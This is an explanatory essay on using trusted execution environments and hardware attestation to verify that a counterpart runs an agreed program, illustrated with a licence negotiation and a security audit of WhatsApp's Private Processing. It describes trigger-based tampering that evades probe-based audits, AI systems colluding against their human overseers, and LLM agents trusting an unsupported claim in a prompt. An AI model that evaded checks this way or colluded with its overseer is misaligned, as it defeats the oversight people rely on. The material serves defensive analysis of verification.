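# Verifying that a counterpart runs the agreed program: trusted execution environments and hardware attestation for AI agreements

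## What has to be checked, and the terms needed to follow it

Remote attestation lets one party obtain evidence, over a network, about which program is running on a computer that someone else controls. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that runs a program shielded from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The processor takes a fingerprint of whatever it loads into the TEE and signs that fingerprint with a key that the chip maker has certified. Cloud companies sell the combination as confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines as protecting data in use by computing on it inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. The usual purpose is to keep a customer's data from the cloud operator. The same technology can serve an agreement in which one party runs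 a program that both have settled on and the other wants to know that it did.

### Two firms and a negotiating program

Firm A wants to sell a licence to firm B. A will take no less than 60 million and B will pay no more than 100 million. Each wants to keep its limit, called its reserve price, secret from the other, because a party that knows the other's reserve price can push the price to it. So they agree on a small program, which B will run on its own server. The program reads both reserve prices, outputs either a price between them or "no deal", and reveals nothing else.

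Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, analyse a similar deal in which the secret is an invention. An inventor has to disclose the idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it can use it without paying. In their baseline model the inventor therefore discloses nothing and gets only what she can earn from the invention herself, a fraction α₀ of its full value. If AI agents for the two sides bargain inside a TEE, which releases the invention on agreement and otherwise deletes the session, she can safely disclose it, and bargaining gives her a share of (1 + α₀)/2. An inventor who could realise 40 per cent of the value alone would get 70 per cent. That gain depends on a secure environment and a program that follows the agreed rule. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, write the rule as a few lines of pseudocode that run the negotiation, return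 the contract if there is a deal and return nothing otherwise.

A can read a program like that in minutes, and B loses nothing by sending it over. But B's server runs whatever B starts on it. B can start a different program that copies A's reserve price into a log before computing the answer. B can let A's engineer inspect the installed program and alter it after she has left. Or B can leave the agreed program alone and run a second program beside it, which could even be another copy of the first. If A's message works in more than one copy, B can feed it to copy after copy, each time with a different pretended limit, and see which ones return a deal. If B halves the range each time, twenty runs are enough to find A's limit among a million possible prices. A still receives an ordinary-looking price or "no deal", which the agreed program might have produced too.

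A also cannot confirm that the counterpart runs the agreed program by sending trial inputs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for API routers, which pass requests from AI agents to model providers and can read everything on the way. A malicious router can wait for a particular keyword, tool name or request count before tampering, so an auditor who runs a finite set of probes sees only good behaviour.

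Some game theory assumes the missing link. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), each agent receives the other's source code before it moves, and the setup stipulates that the copy is valid, which is exactly what A has to check. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that commitments of this kind, including those in the older theory of program equilibrium, can fail when a player can modify the code after inspection, and that a computational agent could keep hidden copies of what it has promised to forget.

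### Four questions

B is the prover here, the party that controls the machine and claims to run the agreed program. A is the verifier, the party that wants evidence for the claim. The standard vocabulary makes slightly finer distinctions. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the device that produces the evidence the attester. It also distinguishes the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. One party can fill both roles, as A does here.

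A needs answers to four questions:

1. Is this the agreed program?
2. Is it running on genuine hardware?
3. Does it do what the deal says?
4. Is anything else running?

A checks that B is running the agreed program by comparing the fingerprint of what B's machine loaded with the fingerprint of what the two firms agreed on. A must already have the agreed fingerprint. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, stresses this condition for agents whose owners keep their code private. When the program is an AI agent, the fingerprint must cover more than code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system called Omega that measures agents, base models, tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) before any of them may influence a run. Agents in Omega include the resulting identity in their messages so other agents can check it before cooperating.

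A fingerprint is only a number, so B could write software that imitates a TEE and returns the number A expects. A therefore also has to check the hardware to confirm that the number comes from a real chip whose maker vouches for it.

People who can read code have to check whether the program does what the deal says, because no chip can. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE faithfully executes whatever code it receives. Suppose A and B had agreed to set the price at the midpoint of their two limits. If the program outputs 80 million and A's limit was 60 million, A can calculate the 100 million limit that B wanted to hide, even though the agreed program ran on genuine hardware.

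Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, found the same gap in a working system. Their system lets a developer prove that a public guardrail, a filter on an AI agent's inputs and outputs, ran on a given response, while keeping the agent itself private. The proof worked, but the guardrail they used, a content-safety model called Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it. The verifier is even worse off if the code is secret, since attestation alone cannot show that unseen code has any particular property. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests having a language model inside a TEE read the secret code and issue an audit tied to the code's fingerprint. This would tell A something about code it cannot read, but the audit would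 be only as good as the model's reading.

The last question arises because the evidence covers only one program. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator can start a second shielded environment with a different model or no monitoring. How much this matters depends on the deal. If A encrypts its reserve price so that only the one attested copy can decrypt it, other programs on B's server do A little harm. But under a treaty that limits what a state may compute, running the undeclared program is itself the violation.

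### Who holds the machine

Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one on someone else's. The questions are the same for every agreement, but the ways to cheat depend on who has the machine.

Whether B owns or rents its server affects who can physically tamper with it. When two firms share a cloud, the cloud company holds the machine. B rents capacity and decides what software to start, but neither firm can open the server's case. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes the hardware root of trust in its cloud, the component that every later check assumes is trustworthy, as outside the cloud provider's control. That is a provider's account of its own product, and the provider's staff still have physical access to the servers. Cameras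 and locked cages deter a rogue employee, but they would not deter B if the server were in B's own building.

The operator of an AI service, or a cloud company it has hired, holds the machine that runs the service, while the user has only a phone or a browser. The user did not write the program, will rarely read it, and depends on software on their own device to do the checking. Checking can be fast. In the guardrail system, verifying a proof took about 5 milliseconds and generating one took about 100, although running the agent and its guardrail inside the TEE added 25 to 38 per cent to response times. The likely cheat is an operator who, for commercial reasons, quietly drops a safeguard or keeps data it promised not to see.

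In an agreement between rival states, the inspected state holds the machines, and the verifier is a foreign government or an inspectorate acting for several. Gloria Z says such a prover may have access to the data centre before any inspector arrives, leverage over chip makers, large intelligence services, and a strong motive to train forbidden models covertly. She thinks relying only on chip makers headquartered in one country would probably be unacceptable in this setting. Commercial TEEs were developed mainly to resist a weaker opponent, the system administrator with full software privileges, so evidence that satisfies a firm renting cloud servers may be much less convincing to a treaty inspector.

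### Layers of software beneath the program

B's power over the negotiating program comes from the software underneath it. Firmware is code stored on the machine's own chips that prepares the memory and attached devices before any operating system starts. A cloud server usually also runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and the negotiating program would run inside one. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can read it. B could therefore read A's reserve price from memory even while the agreed program was running unaltered.

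A TEE is meant to take this power away. The processor encrypts the program's data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it only for computation. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this design protects both the data and the code even when an attacker has compromised the operating system. The host, meaning all of the operator's software outside the TEE, still allots memory and processor time to the program and can observe which parts of memory the program touches, and when. But it can now read only ciphertext instead of A's price. A TEE can protect a single application or a whole virtual machine.

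### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

The fingerprint is a hash. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file with one character changed gives an unrelated one. The hash works as a fingerprint because H is collision resistant, meaning nobody has a feasible way to find two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y). So B cannot prepare a harmless program for A to read and one that breaks the agreement but has the same hash. But if B computes the hash and emails it to A, B can hash the agreed file and run another. In a TEE, the hardware hashes what it has actually loaded, and engineers call the result a measurement.

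A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this message. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key, which is used for the check. Producing a valid signature on a new message is infeasible without the secret key. A chip with a TEE has a secret attestation key for signing. A has never dealt with this particular chip, so A cannot tell from the signature alone whether the key belongs to a genuine one. A therefore also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder, in this case a genuine chip. Often the chip maker certifies an intermediate key, which is then used to certify the chip's key. This certificate chain ends at a root key of the chip maker, which A obtained beforehand and has decided to trust.

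B might still save a valid report from Monday, when the agreed program was running, and send it again on Friday. A prevents this with a nonce, an unpredictable number that A chooses for each check and that the chip must include in what it signs. If the signed report contains the right number, A knows that the chip signed it after A chose the number. But Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may have been produced long before the signing.

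An attestation report contains the measurement, details of the hardware and firmware that took it, A's nonce, and the chip's signature over all of it. The report can also include the program's own public key, which A can use to encrypt its reserve price to that specific program. If the checks succeed, A has evidence that the approved software started in a genuine TEE. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on how well the TEE is built, how current the list of approved measurements is, and how trustworthy the hardware vendor is. To test whether verification catches crude tampering, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed document in a hundred, and the response shown to the user in another hundred. Verification caught every case, though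 none of the trials attacked the hardware.

When an AI agent handles A's side of the deal, the evidence also has to reach the agent, which cannot detect whether it is inside a TEE and must rely on the text it is given. Bottazzi and Park tested ten language models as sellers of an invention and had one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, score every reply, including its own, from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected environment and 0.45 when it claimed a TEE without evidence. A passing attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failing one cut it to 0.09. After a pass, seven models disclosed more than they had on the claim alone and three disclosed less. The attestation was a stand-in, a tool that returned true or false with no TEE behind it, so the experiment measured how the models reacted to a verdict and did not ask them to examine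 a report. Even so, an unsupported sentence in the prompt raised the average more than a successful check did. That is a reason for A to leave the decision to ordinary software instead of its agent. The software would withhold the reserve price until the report has passed, much as the client in Xie and colleagues' router withholds a user's request.

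## How much assurance a deal needs

B's report may be false even after A's software has checked it and released the reserve price, because B may have stolen an attestation key or tampered with the chip. How much of that risk A should accept depends on what A gains when the report is true, which game theory can describe fairly exactly.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each firm runs part of the negotiation on its own server. Cooperating then means running the agreed program, and defecting means running a doctored one. In this table A's payoff comes first:

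| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

In a 2004 version of this game by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code before picking an action. One such program is "cooperate if the other code is identical to mine, otherwise defect". If both firms submit it, both cooperate and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, so B gets at most 1 and can no longer collect the 5. Neither firm gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

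His general theorem applies well beyond this game. Programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it (as restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). In this game, that lowest payoff is 1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended the idea to players with secrets, which is closer to the licence deal. In their example, two countries may fight over territory. The second could avoid war by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors who measured its strength would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. So the second country refuses inspection, and if the first thinks a strong army unlikely enough, they fight. DiGiovanni and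 Clifton give each side a device that discloses the secret only to a counterpart whose own device is the expected one. Peaceful outcomes then become equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems can't yet make such commitments.

### Exact copies, proofs and simulations

An equality test rejects programs that differ only trivially. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone else writes a slightly different version of the matching program, the two versions defect on each other, although both were built to cooperate. Comparing hashes has the same fault, since a harmless update changes the hash as completely as a malicious one.

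One remedy is to have the program analyze what the other code will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when the opponent will too.

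Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though the requirement seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Both can find a proof because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The argument does not need identical code, or even the same programming language.

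Readable code can still behave in surprising ways. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. Two CUPODs with large limits defect on each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and also settles the case of DUPOC against CUPOD for its own proof system, where DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

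Proofs are also of little use against a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate their opponent instead. The simplest cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that averages 19 simulations and ends with probability 1. A program that always defects would average 1.2 against it (5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise), compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. But simulation requires each side to give the other something it can run, which for an AI company could mean the model itself.

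### If the code shown is not the code run

All of these results assume that the code a program reads is the code its opponent runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap in a program that takes any action the player chooses, and the opponent cannot tell it from the original, the only outcomes left are the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Source code sent by email gives A no assurance that its opponent runs that code, and testing the program on trial inputs gives A little.

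With attestation, B cannot freely swap programs, but a report that A has accepted may still be false, with probability q. If A deals, it gets 3 when the report is true and 0 when it is false, an average of 3(1 − q). If it refuses, it gets 1. So A should deal when 3(1 − q) > 1, or when q is below 2/3.

That is a low standard. A should deal even if the report is somewhat more likely to be false than true, because A gains 2 over refusing if the deal is honest and loses only 1 if A is cheated. More generally, if A gains G over refusing from an honest deal and loses L from a dishonest one, A should deal when q < G/(G + L).

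In the licence deal, an honest run at the midpoint price of 80 million leaves A 20 million better off than walking away. If B learns A's limit, B will offer barely more than 60 million, and A gains almost nothing but is no worse off than without a sale. If B also told other buyers, and that cost A 30 million in future sales, the threshold for q would be 20/50, or 0.4. A state that would gain 2 from a treaty but lose 98 if its rival secretly broke it should sign only if q is below 0.02. An attestation report that gives A enough assurance could therefore be too weak for the state.

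### What keeps B honest

The probability q is not a fixed property of the chip, because B decides whether to forge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, forging raises B's payoff from 3 to 5, a gain of 2. Against that B has to set the cost of forging and any penalty it expects. Write g for the gain, c for the cost of forging, p for the probability that A detects it and F for the penalty. A self-interested B stays honest if

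g < c + pF.

With a gain of 2, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Cost of forging | Detection 50% | Detection 10% | Detection 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

A needs no penalty if the forging cost per deal, c, is above 2. But if B spends 10 on equipment and uses it in a hundred deals, c is only 0.1, so an attack that looks too expensive for one contract may pay for itself over many.

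Detection is harder to achieve, because a forged report signed with a genuine attestation key looks exactly like a true one. The report itself therefore adds almost nothing to p. Detection has to come from another source, such as rechecking a random sample of B's work or a tip from an employee.

A very large F does not reliably make up for a small p, because honest provers also fail checks, for instance after a botched firmware update. An honest B gains 2 from dealing, so if one honest prover in a hundred is wrongly accused, a penalty of 200 cancels that gain on average and B has no reason to deal. Someone also has to be able to collect the penalty. A firm can sue another firm or hold a deposit from it, but a software agent may return under a new name, and a state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating may not fear anything its rivals could do afterwards.

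The condition assumes that B keeps its gain even when caught, as it would after reading a secret. If detection comes early enough to stop B from gaining, the condition becomes (1 − p)g < c + pF, which is easier to meet. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and no forging cost, the penalty then has to exceed 2 instead of 4.

Cryptographers have a model for provers of this kind. Before 2007 they mostly designed protocols either for semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they see, or for malicious parties, who may break the rules in any way. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell added the covert adversary, which cheats if it expects not to be caught. A protocol in their model has a deterrence factor ε if the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

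One way to get a high deterrence factor is to have B prepare ten encrypted copies of a computation. A picks nine at random, makes B open them, and uses the tenth. If B has doctored one copy, B escapes detection only if A leaves that copy closed, so ε is 0.9. A penalty of about 2.3 is then enough to deter B, even if cheating costs B nothing and B keeps its gain of 2 when caught. Aumann and Lindell also distinguish protocols that let a caught cheater learn the other side's secret from stricter ones that don't, much like the two versions of the condition above.

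A cloud company that sells confidentiality to thousands of customers fits the covert model well. But in that model the protocol deters cheating by catching it, while a TEE deters cheating mostly by making forgery expensive. If B can forge cheaply on its own premises and nobody samples its work, both c and p are close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly matters.

### TEEs as commitment devices and mediators

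A commitment device binds a player to a course of action in a way others can believe. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) criticise research on cooperation between AI agents for tending to take such devices for granted. They describe two ways to build one. The first is a cryptographic proof that the committed program produced the result, which in 2023 made running a neural network 10 to 20 times slower and worked for models up to about the size of GPT-2. The second is to monitor the players and penalise defection. This takes fewer resources and is more common, but it fails when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the penalty, and they cite an incident that cost 20 million dollars. They propose using cryptography and blockchains. A TEE is a third way, much faster than the proofs but dependent on the hardware.

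Players can also rely on a mediator, a third party that collects their messages and tells each what to do. Sun and colleagues use a traffic-light game to show why the mediator's honesty matters. Two drivers who follow a random signal average about 4.3 points each per round. A driver who bribes the mediator to always give it right of way gets 7, so it gains from any bribe below about 2.7 points per round. Because the signal is supposed to be random, a single round can't show whether the mediator is honest.

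A mediator program cannot be bribed if it runs in a TEE and both drivers have read its code. But verified code still acts on whatever inputs it receives. Sun and colleagues note that an owner could modify a car to misread the signal. In the licence deal, B could enter a false limit of 70 million to bring the midpoint down.

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* takes a related approach for AI agents whose code nobody can usefully read. Each agent acts through a software wrapper that binds it to the action it has declared. A proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean shows that, under this arrangement, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection. The result holds for Stag Hunt games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will and defects only from fear that the other won't. It does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player is tempted to defect even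 if the other cooperates. The result also assumes that the component reporting the declarations does so accurately. Attestation by a TEE is one way to justify that assumption, but Ondras only sketches it.

*NDAI Agreements*, which proposes a TEE as the place where an inventor and an investor bargain, has the most explicit condition on reliability. Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that at least k of them must collude to recover it. Each colluding provider gets a share ω/k of a secret worth ω, and pays a penalty C if caught. With pₖ as the probability that the group is caught, the secret is safe if

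(1 − pₖ) ω/k ≤ pₖ C.

They work through a case with five providers, three of which must collude. They assume a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting a breach at one provider and that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to spot, which makes the chance of detecting a breach involving three providers 4.4 per cent. The secret may then be worth up to 0.138 times C. For C they use everything a provider would lose if its confidential computing business collapsed, about 7.5 billion dollars, which gives a limit of roughly 1 billion dollars.

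They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. If breaching three providers is only as easy to detect as three independent breaches, the same formula gives about 340 million. With a single provider, it gives 38 million. If a secret is worth more than the limit, the inventor can choose to disclose only a part worth no more than the limit, so the parties can reduce the size of a deal to match the assurance they have.

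The larger problem is that the condition describes how to deter a cloud provider, since C is what a cloud provider with a business to protect would lose. If B owns the machine and has no cloud customers, the calculation has to use B's own penalty and the chance of catching B, and both are likely to be far less favourable.

The agents inside the TEE can also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues limit the damage by giving the buyer's agent a fixed budget and letting the seller's agent refuse low offers. In their most extreme case, payments can be off by twice the highest honest price, and the buyer still profits on average if the seller's share of the value is below 6/11. But their bargaining rule gives the seller at least half, so with errors that large the buyer profits on average only if the seller could earn very little alone.

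### Lopsided deals, threats and collusion

Tennenholtz's theorem covers unattractive bargains as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, B could submit a program that cooperates one time in three if A's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. If A submits the matching program, A averages 1 and B averages 4.33. Neither can do better by switching alone, so this too is an equilibrium, although A gets no more than it would by refusing. Sun and colleagues report a similar outcome among learning agents, one of which proposed contracts that took nearly all the surplus. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that credible commitment makes threats more efficient. A target has less reason to suspect a bluff when the blackmailer's attested program will carry out the threat automatically.

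Cooperation can also harm people outside the deal. Cartels often break down because members secretly undercut the agreed price, and firms that could verify each other's pricing software would have less reason to fear being undercut. Duclaux and colleagues worry about the same problem in AI oversight, where one AI system checks or argues against another. If each system is tempted to report the other but both do better if both keep quiet, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on them.

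They tested how much information the programs need about each other for this to happen. They used eight small programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and changed the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 3, 2, 0 and −1. At a transparency of 0, a program received no information about its opponent, and at 1 it could identify its opponent exactly. They also varied how much confidence a program required before it cooperated. In simulated populations where the more successful programs became more common, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When 50 per cent was enough, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information the programs received. Mutual defection remained an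 equilibrium even at full transparency.

These programs are only a few lines long, and the results for some pairings depend on an unsolved question in logic. If the answer differs from the one assumed, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single threshold. We can therefore infer little about large AI models from the exact figures. The low thresholds are still a reason for caution, because agents may know that they come from the same model family, which already gives them some transparency. An operator who uses attestation to check both an AI system and its AI overseer can at least keep the reports from the two agents, though this won't erase what they already know about each other.

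## Fixing the agreed program so that it can be recognised

A and B have agreed on source code, the text that programmers write and A can read. But B's processor will measure the machine code and data that B loads. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a different compiler version or setting usually gives a different hash even if the program behaves identically. So the two firms have to agree on one reference hash for the program before B starts it.

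### From source code to a reference hash

The firms first pin everything that goes into the program, which means identifying each item by its hash instead of its version number, because whoever runs a download server can change the contents without changing the version number. They pin the source code, the compiler, the build instructions and the dependencies, which are other people's software that the program uses. If the program will run in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that shields a whole virtual machine, they also have to pin the operating system.

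Each firm then builds the program on its own computers, and the two compare hashes. At first the hashes often differ, because compilers may write the date or a folder name into the file, or process the source files in whatever order the disk lists them. Once engineers have fixed the date, the paths and the order, the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can turn the same inputs into an identical file. If A's hash matches B's, A no longer has to trust B's build machine.

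The firms then publish the release in a transparency log, a public, append-only record of released versions. Finally, they record the measurement that A should expect. The chip measures the starting state of the whole TEE, so the measurement differs from the hash of the program file, but both firms can calculate it in advance from the finished image. The contract should also say who may approve a new measurement. A security patch changes the measurement, and without this rule B would have to choose between running software with a known flaw and failing A's check.

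Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE deployments and found that 91 per cent were not reproducible. In 80 per cent, the developers had not provided the source code, a reference build to compare with, or both. An outsider can check whether the measurement of a non-reproducible system has changed, but cannot confirm by rebuilding which source code it came from.

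### When A cannot rebuild the program

If the build is not reproducible, the firms can use a builder they both trust, which signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs, called provenance. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades provenance. Level 1 requires only that it exists. At level 2 a hosted build service must sign it, and at level 3 the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. Gloria Z mentions GitHub Actions, an automated build service, as a typical trusted builder.

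Provenance is weaker evidence than a reproducible build, because A learns only what the builder claims to have done. An intruder who controls the builder can put a valid signature on a false claim. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds shipped a backdoored update under its own valid signature, because attackers had swapped a source file during the build. Anyone able to rebuild the update from the reviewed source would have got a different hash. But according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), rebuilding requires the complete set of build tools, a build environment that always gives the same result, and about as much computing power as the original build. It also requires the source code, which B may want to keep secret.

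For secret code, the builder itself can run in a TEE. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), which takes the idea from Hugenroth and colleagues, the builder hashes the private source code and the build settings, builds the program, and measures the result. The hardware then signs a report containing both hashes and the measurement. A never receives the source or the program, but learns that source code with a certain hash produced a program with a certain measurement. An auditor who has read the source in confidence can compute its hash and confirm that it is the same code. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes similar certificates for services such as Apple's private AI cloud, whose users otherwise have to trust the provider's published measurement.

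A must still recognise the builder. *Attestable Audit* requires it to be open source and reproducible, or at least available as a public binary. *Kettle* (2026), another system for building inside a TEE, solves this by making each of its own releases reproducible. If the builder is reproducible, A can recognise programs from many builds that outsiders cannot repeat, but A then also relies on the TEE in which the builder ran.

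### Thompson's compiler

If both firms use the same compiler, matching hashes don't rule out a backdoor inserted by that compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password while translating it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would find that trick, so he added a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it translates a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete both tricks from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the infected compiler would still get an infected compiler.

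If A and B both used such a compiler, they would get the same doctored pricing program and the same hash.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A suspects compiler K, whose developers say they compiled its public source code with K itself. A compiles K's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result should behave as K's source specifies, but its bytes differ from K's because T generates different machine code. A then compiles K's source again with this new compiler. If K matches its source and compiles reproducibly, the final file is identical to K. If K contains Thompson's trick, the files differ, unless T contains a matching trick. The test suits rival parties because each can supply a compiler that the other is unlikely to have corrupted.

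Another reply is to start from a program so small that people can check every byte, and to build all later tools from source. In 2023 the GNU Guix project reported building a modern compiler through a chain of steps that began with a 357-byte program, although a larger existing program still coordinated the steps. Neither reply covers the hardware that runs the build, and Thompson warned that the same trick could be hidden in a processor's microcode.

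### What a transparency log adds

The operator of a transparency log can add entries but cannot alter or remove one without others being able to detect it. Many logs use a Merkle tree for this. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Any change to an entry changes the root. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only about 20 hashes, from which A can recompute the root. Users also need to compare roots, because a dishonest operator could show A one list and everyone else a different one.

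A log leaves a record of a harmful release that somebody can examine, but it does not prevent the release. For a single deal between two firms, a signed copy of the reference hash is nearly as useful. A log is more useful when a service has millions of users and changes its software every week, because the operator then cannot give one user a special version without publishing it.

One such service, WhatsApp's Private Processing, runs AI features such as message summaries on Meta's servers, inside TEEs meant to keep Meta from reading the messages. The WhatsApp app connects only if the internet company Cloudflare has logged the server's measurement. According to NCC Group (2025), which assessed the service for Meta, the log contains TEE images and hashes of prompts. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says the log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, so users depend on Cloudflare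 to keep it honestly. Meta releases the logged binaries to eligible researchers but keeps the model weights and system prompts private.

### What the measurement must cover

Everything that can change the program's behaviour has to be in the measurement, or the agreed hash will fit more than one program. For an AI system, the list is long:

| Component | What B could do if the measurement left it out |
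|---|---|
| Firmware and kernel (the core of the operating system) | Read A's data from inside the TEE |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Copy A's messages into a log |
| Configuration | Turn on debugging or turn off a safeguard |
| Environment variables, settings that programs read when they start | Load extra code into an approved program |
| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | Tell the model to favour B |
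| Filters on inputs and outputs | Substitute a filter that lets everything through |
| Weights, the numbers a model has learned | Run a different model |

The chip needs to hash only part of this at launch. In Meta's system, it measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and a small starter file system. The starter file system checks the main file system against a stored hash. Software in the main file system then checks the application, the weights and the prompts before loading them. Meta can run different versions of the application on the same base image, so the launch measurement alone does not identify the whole system. The signed report therefore also covers evidence of what the machine loaded later.

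### What the WhatsApp audit found

Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch, and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems. Eight were severe, and two of those concerned data that the measurement did not cover.

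When a virtual machine started, it read environment variables from a disk image that the host supplied and the chip had not measured. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program. A Meta engineer could have pointed it to a malicious file disguised as a transparency proof, which the system would have copied in with the real proofs. The malicious code would then have run with full privileges while the machine still passed attestation. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters that contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

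The ACPI tables, in which the host describes the hardware to the operating system, had the same weakness. These tables can contain small programs, and the auditors used one to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader, which starts the kernel, with one that compares the tables with a measured hash.

A check can also exist and have no effect. The auditors altered a file so that it no longer matched its logged hash. The checking service reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Meta has since changed the main service to start only after the check succeeds.

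WhatsApp's app also did not check which of Cloudflare's logs a proof came from, so it would have accepted an entry in an unmonitored test log. Proofs never expired, so an insider could have brought back an old version with a known flaw. The app now accepts only certain logs, and proofs for virtual machine images expire after three weeks. Meta also added the missing nonce to attestation reports and made the app check the firmware's reported patch level against AMD's certificate.

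Two severe problems were only partly fixed. The app's check did not tie attestation reports to Meta's machines, so an attacker might have used a chip they had physically compromised elsewhere. Meta now logs a hash of each chip's certificate, but outsiders cannot tell from the log whether a chip is intact.

Outsiders also could not rebuild the virtual machine images, and Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader by hand. Hess and colleagues describe how a single engineer might have exploited this by changing the bootloader to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered bootloader would still pass ordinary tests, and its measurement would go into the public log. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could find a matching malicious file by trial and error. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records of every binary, but the images were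 still not fully reproducible at the last review.

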